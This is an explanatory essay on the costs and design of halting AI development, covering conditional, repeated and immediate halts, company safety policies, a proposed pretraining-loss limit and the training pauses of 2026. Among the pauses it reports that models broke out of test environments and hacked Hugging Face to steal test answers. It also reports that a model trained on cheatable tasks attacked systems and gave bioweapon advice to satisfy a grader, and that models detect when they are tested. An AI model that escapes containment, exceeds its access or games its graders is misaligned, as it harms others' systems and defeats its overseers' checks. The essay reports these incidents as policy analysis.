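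Economists have studied similar choices since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the choice between developing a wilderness and preserving it. Development is irreversible, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. If they expect to learn more about its value, they have an extra reason to wait. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

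A halt preserves the option to resume AI development but produces little of the information people would need to decide whether to do so, because information about where AI stalls comes largely from developing it. Arrow and Fisher's argument seems to favour a halt because extinction is irreversible, but it assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*.

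A halt may also be hard to reverse. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when companies have bought equipment with only one use. If a long halt led companies to scrap AI data centres and researchers to change careers, ending the halt wouldn't restore the old pace of progress. A temporary halt can also become permanent if politicians find it easier to extend than to lift.

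A positive quasi-option value also does not justify waiting by itself. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes it from a measure devised by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Quasi-option value measures only what people gain by learning if they preserve the land, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving it when they can learn. For instance, if what people learned during a halt were worth 2G, but the halt cost 3G and had no other benefit, it would be a mistake.

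### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that people can learn about both by developing it further and by letting time pass. Developing it further risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Some facts can't be learned without both, such as a side effect that appears only after people have used a powerful system for several years.

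In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm, or gains more from success, than society does. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would develop the technology itself, given the evidence so far, and makes that level the legal maximum. The company may go more slowly if it learns something worrying, and society should welcome that caution because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants.

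The result supports slowing down while continuing to learn, but it doesn't determine the right speed. If further development looks dangerous enough, the maximum could stay at the present level for years, which would amount to a halt. The regulator must also be able to monitor and enforce the limit. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), notes that the people who understand a new technology best may have little reason to tell regulators the truth about it. Therefore, what a company learns by continuing may not help anyone else decide when to stop.

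Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call for a pause in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI hasn't caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The second point is sound, but a six-month pause would only have delayed those lessons by about six months. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, since a 5% risk would still have left a 95% chance of no catastrophe.

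People learn mainly about p if development continues, but they can learn about B during a halt that allows safety research. Learning about B may be more useful, because at moderate values of p the decision depends mostly on whether B exceeds A. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. In Gan's main scenario, a regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit without delaying AI by more than a year. The regulator can do this only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and has to write the rules before finding out whether it is.

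*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that safety research is unlikely to make much progress during a halt in AI development. It argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly produced theory. That is a good reason not to have halted AI in 2015. Researchers in a halt today could experiment on far more capable models, although they might still miss dangers that appear only in stronger ones.

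## Does a halt that begins only at a danger threshold cost nothing if progress stalls?

Such a halt costs very little if the threshold tracks danger accurately and AI progress stalls below it, because the halt never begins and people pay only for testing AI and staying ready to stop. But regulators may set the threshold in the wrong place, developers may find ways around it, and companies have already weakened some of their promises to stop.

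### How the condition removes most of the cost

Suppose AI scores 100 on some capability index today, and governments will halt development if it reaches 150. If progress stalls at 135, the halt never begins, and people get all 35 points of improvement that a permanent halt today would have given up. Because development continues below the threshold, people also keep learning whether AI is stalling, which they could not do under an immediate halt.

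Making a pause begin only at a danger threshold matters most to people who expect AI progress to stall. In the earlier example, a one-year pause cost 0.86G if AI was going to stall, where G is the yearly value of the improvement still to come. Someone 99% sure of a stall would therefore support the pause only if it would avert at least 95G of harm in the case where AI didn't stall. Suppose instead that the pause begins only at the threshold, and that testing for the threshold costs 0.01G whether or not AI stalls, which is about $16 billion if G is 5% of US GDP. With the other figures unchanged, the harm the pause must avert falls to 10G + 0.01G/0.01 = 11G, close to the roughly 10G required by someone certain that AI won't stall. People who completely disagree about whether AGI is possible can therefore support the same conditional halt, because the sceptics expect it never to begin.

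Testing and monitoring aren't free, however. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the training and testing themselves. That expense would continue after a stall, though developers would want to monitor capable models even if nobody planned a halt.

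### If-then commitments

The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop at once. Others proposed that year that developers stop only when tests found dangerous abilities. For example, a rule might require a pause once an AI agent can reliably complete most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers. Development would resume when the developer had good evidence that the AI wouldn't cause the harm in question. Such a rule is easier to support than an immediate halt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing.

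Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later called such promises "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if an AI can do a certain dangerous thing, then its developer must delay the AI until certain safeguards are in place.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other companies followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists elements these policies share, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Halting deployment is a weaker promise than halting development, because a company can withhold a model from customers while continuing to train it and use it internally.

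The promises are voluntary, and companies have changed them as the thresholds came closer. Anthropic originally promised to define each risk level before its models reached the one below it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

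In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI still promises to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. The company decides for itself what is unacceptable. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it has also pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of its safety policy until it can build better controls.

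On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. It tightened monitoring and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, but let others continue. It released Astra within weeks. The promise therefore produced a partial slowdown. That may have been reasonable if the new controls were good enough, but outsiders had no agreed standard for judging them.

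### Repeated halts

A single halt may be too short, or may come before researchers know what to look for. One alternative is to halt for six months whenever AI gains another ten points. If AI starts at 100 and has a ceiling at 135, development halts at 110, 120 and 130, for a total of 18 months. If there is no ceiling and AGI is at 200, development halts nine times before AGI, from 110 to 190, and AGI arrives four and a half years late.

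A ceiling on AI progress therefore limits the number of halts as well as the number of large improvements, so sceptics who expect a low ceiling should expect few halts.

Repeated halts also cost less than one early halt of the same total length. If every point is worth the same amount each year and we ignore discounting, an 18-month halt at 100 delays all 35 remaining points by 18 months and costs 1.5G. With three separate six-month halts, the first ten points arrive on time, the next ten are six months late, the next ten are a year late, and the last five are 18 months late, for a total cost of about 0.64G.

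The faster AI improves, the more the halts slow it down.

| Points gained per year of development | Time to gain ten points | Time including the halt | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 months | 30 months | 4 |
| 10 | 12 months | 18 months | 6.7 |
| 20 | 6 months | 12 months | 10 |
| 40 | 3 months | 9 months | 13.3 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 7 months | 16.7 |

AI can't gain more than 20 points a year on average, however fast development becomes, because every ten points trigger a six-month halt. This limit would be useful if AI began to speed up its own development, and it would hardly matter if progress was already slow. The rule would have to require more than one halt for a large jump. If a model that went from 105 to 125 triggered only one, companies could avoid halts by improving their models in bigger steps, which would be more dangerous.

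Whether the number of halts is limited depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose the gap between AI and its ceiling halves every two years, and regulators call a halt at each halving. The halts would continue forever, even as the improvements became tiny on the original index. Continuing to call them might still be sensible if each halving made AI much more reliable and so more dangerous.

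Anthropic has adopted a mild, repeated halt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model (one more capable than any earlier model) before using it to improve future models. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produced three such models a year, the 14-day waits would total 42 days and the 90-day waits 270.

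These waits restrict much less than a full halt, since researchers can keep working with older models. But their structure suits a sceptic who expects progress to stall, because a company that had stopped making more capable models would never have to wait again.

### Thresholds in the wrong place

A halt that begins at too low a threshold stops harmless progress. If AI becomes dangerous at a capability level of 150 but would stall at 135, a permanent halt at 110 gives up 25 points of capability without preventing any danger.

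Thresholds based on computing power are especially likely to trigger a halt even when progress has stalled. Companies might respond to a stall by training much larger models, which could exceed the threshold without being any more capable. A conditional halt therefore saves money in a stall only if its threshold is based on capability or danger.

Computing power is more useful for deciding which models to test. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Quartz, 2026). The rule would cover only companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government could block or delay a deployment only if it posed a catastrophic risk, so the rule would add little expense beyond the tests for the developer of a large but harmless model.

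A threshold that is too high can be worse, because the halt may never begin. If AI becomes dangerous at 120 and stalls at 135, a threshold of 150 gives no protection. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that some outside experts thought the episode might have reached OpenAI's "critical" level. OpenAI was testing the models at the time, so the tests themselves created the opportunity for harm.

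Regulators can leave a safety margin, but the halt may then prevent some harmless progress, which the condition was supposed to avoid. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a capability score of 150 and a new model can score up to 15 points higher than the last. To be safe, development has to stop at 135. If progress would have stalled at 140 anyway, the halt gives up five harmless points. The less people know about where the danger starts and how large the next jump will be, the larger the margin has to be and the more a conditional halt resembles an immediate one.

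Tests can also give false alarms. Suppose regulators test AI every three months, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a danger that isn't there. The chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 87%. If regulators act only when two independent tests both find a danger, that chance falls to about 10%. But if each test detects a real danger 90% of the time, both will detect it only 81% of the time. A false alarm after AI has stalled does little harm because there is no further progress to lose, while an earlier one does as much harm as any other halt of the same length.

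### The proposed limit on pretraining loss

These problems are central to a debate that began in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in an essay. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit to development, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not go beyond it until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems check the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Further limits would follow, so the proposal amounts to a series of conditional halts, each lasting as long as the safety work takes.

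Pachocki worried about AI doing research on pretraining. He thought a rapid series of improvements, like the one in mathematics, was conceivable as soon as 2027, and that research on alignment and monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He prefers loss to ordinary tests because tests go out of date. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had become too easy by about the time of GPT-4, but developers can still compare models by their loss. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power doesn't account for.

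Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, supported the idea on 30 November. They want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Without a number, nobody can tell whether the threshold would stop harmless progress or come too late.

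Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, he pointed out that a cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. For example, a cap of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too and had listed the same weakness himself. How the measurements are combined is important. Suppose the limits are a loss of 0.88 and a score of 145 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 breaks only the first and o3 only the second. A rule that halts development when a model breaks either limit would stop both models, but it would cause more false alarms. A rule that requires a model to break both limits would stop neither and would miss more dangers.

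Loss can also be a poor measure of whether AI has stalled. A limit of 0.85 would never have taken effect between 2023 and late 2025, although OpenAI's models were improving rapidly. Conversely, models could cross the limit just by getting better at predicting trivial details of code, without gaining any useful ability.

Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so a company could stay within the limit by training on less code, and its model might still become more capable in biology.

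Restricting only pretraining could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat to get high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models showed slightly less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If larger pretrained models are better behaved, a limit that kept models small could make AI less safe. Kaplan cautions that such scores are hard to interpret because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

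Different companies' losses are also hard to compare. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that companies may need to measure bits per byte, which divides a model's total loss on a text by the text's size in bytes. If the file in the earlier two-tokenizer example contains 4,000 bytes, the old model scores 0.328 bits per byte and the new one 0.294, showing the improvement that loss per token did not. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that comparisons between companies can wait, since the trend within each company's models matters more at first.

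Instead of a single limit, Kaplan wants a combination of measures:

- tests of finished models' capabilities
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors who work inside the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one

Capability tests would detect gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not reflect. But the tests become too easy, and models may behave differently when they recognise one. Loss is less vulnerable to both problems, so it is worth keeping as one of the measures even if Kaplan is right about its weaknesses.

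### Halts that start at once

The 2023 letter called for a fixed six-month pause that didn't depend on any test of danger. If AI had been about to stall, the pause would have delayed harmless progress by that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense at the time because researchers could have learned little from the models of 2023, which couldn't act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down because current models offer much more to study.

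*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a draft treaty that would also take effect at once, though it includes thresholds. Training DeepSeek-R1, an AI model from early 2025, already took about four times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many companies that have no plans to build AGI.

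The researchers acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They think the treaty is worthwhile because they consider a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They prefer a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

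The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody will ever be able to show that they can build it safely, so the halt and its costs might never end, even though the danger was never real.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need. It doesn't ask for a halt. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the day after publication, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. If AI stalls, developing these tools will have cost far less than a halt. Without them, a government may be unable to enforce a conditional halt when AI reaches the danger threshold.

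In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree immediately on how to pace development, until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken capability progress. Such an agreement would slow AI before it reached any stated level of danger.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have carried out several pauses of their own. The table below draws on the OpenAI account from August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) and The Straits Times.

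| Company and month | What stopped | How long | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month | None given |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer | "Great cost and delays" from the wider security work |
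| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks | None given |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not given | "Real competitive cost" |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None given |

The summer pauses followed incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and so did the September one, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These were conditional halts of a sort, but they began after something had already gone wrong. Amodei described the November delay as a precaution not prompted by any incident. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler welcomed the summer pauses but called for predictable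 pacing that outsiders can verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Neither company estimated its losses in money, and a competitive cost is different from the gross cost of a halt. If customers leave OpenAI for a rival during a pause, the rival gains the revenue OpenAI loses, so the world may lose very little. If every company paused together, none would lose customers to the others, but everyone would wait longer for better AI. The companies' experience is therefore weak evidence of what a general halt would cost.

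The April freeze and the summer pause didn't stop progress at Anthropic. The acceleration METR found there came in a period that included both. Growth might have been faster without them, but pausing part of a company's work for a few weeks evidently has a limited effect.

There is better evidence of what the companies did with the time. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using for reinforcement learning, and it stopped using those tasks until it had fixed them. To test how much such problems matter, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. During the November delay, Anthropic found and fixed over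 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Short pauses can therefore produce useful safety work, though Anthropic's later incidents show that the April freeze hadn't solved the problem.

### Starting a halt once AI is lucrative

A conditional halt works only if people actually stop when AI reaches the threshold, and several pressures could make that less likely.

AI capable enough to be dangerous will probably also be very profitable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market's value is already tied to expectations about AI. A government that triggered a halt could therefore be blamed for a crash, while nobody would see the catastrophe it prevented. Companies would have a reason to dispute the test results, because stopping would certainly reduce their income, while the danger of continuing would be uncertain.

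According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its share sale that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". More capable AI could make a halt harder to enforce, because it would help small groups do advanced AI research in secret.

Each company and country also fears that others will carry on if it stops. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". This problem affects immediate halts too, but it may get worse as the rewards for winning grow.

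Other pressures, however, could increase support for a halt. Clear evidence of danger could persuade people who would never have supported a halt as a precaution, and widespread job losses could turn voters against AI. The Hugging Face incident changed minds within the industry in a few weeks, although the companies resumed most of their work soon afterwards.

Governments could write the trigger for a halt into law in advance, which would make the halt more likely to begin. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation that would require testing, place auditors inside companies and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. Diario TI reports that he wants public agencies or licensed outside bodies to be able to block training as well as deployment, whereas OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies.

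Mowshowitz doubts the legal tests would have much force. He argues in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being candid, and that companies haven't given outside evaluators the full access they promised. A regulator who relied on such reports might not find out that AI had reached the threshold until it was too late to stop.
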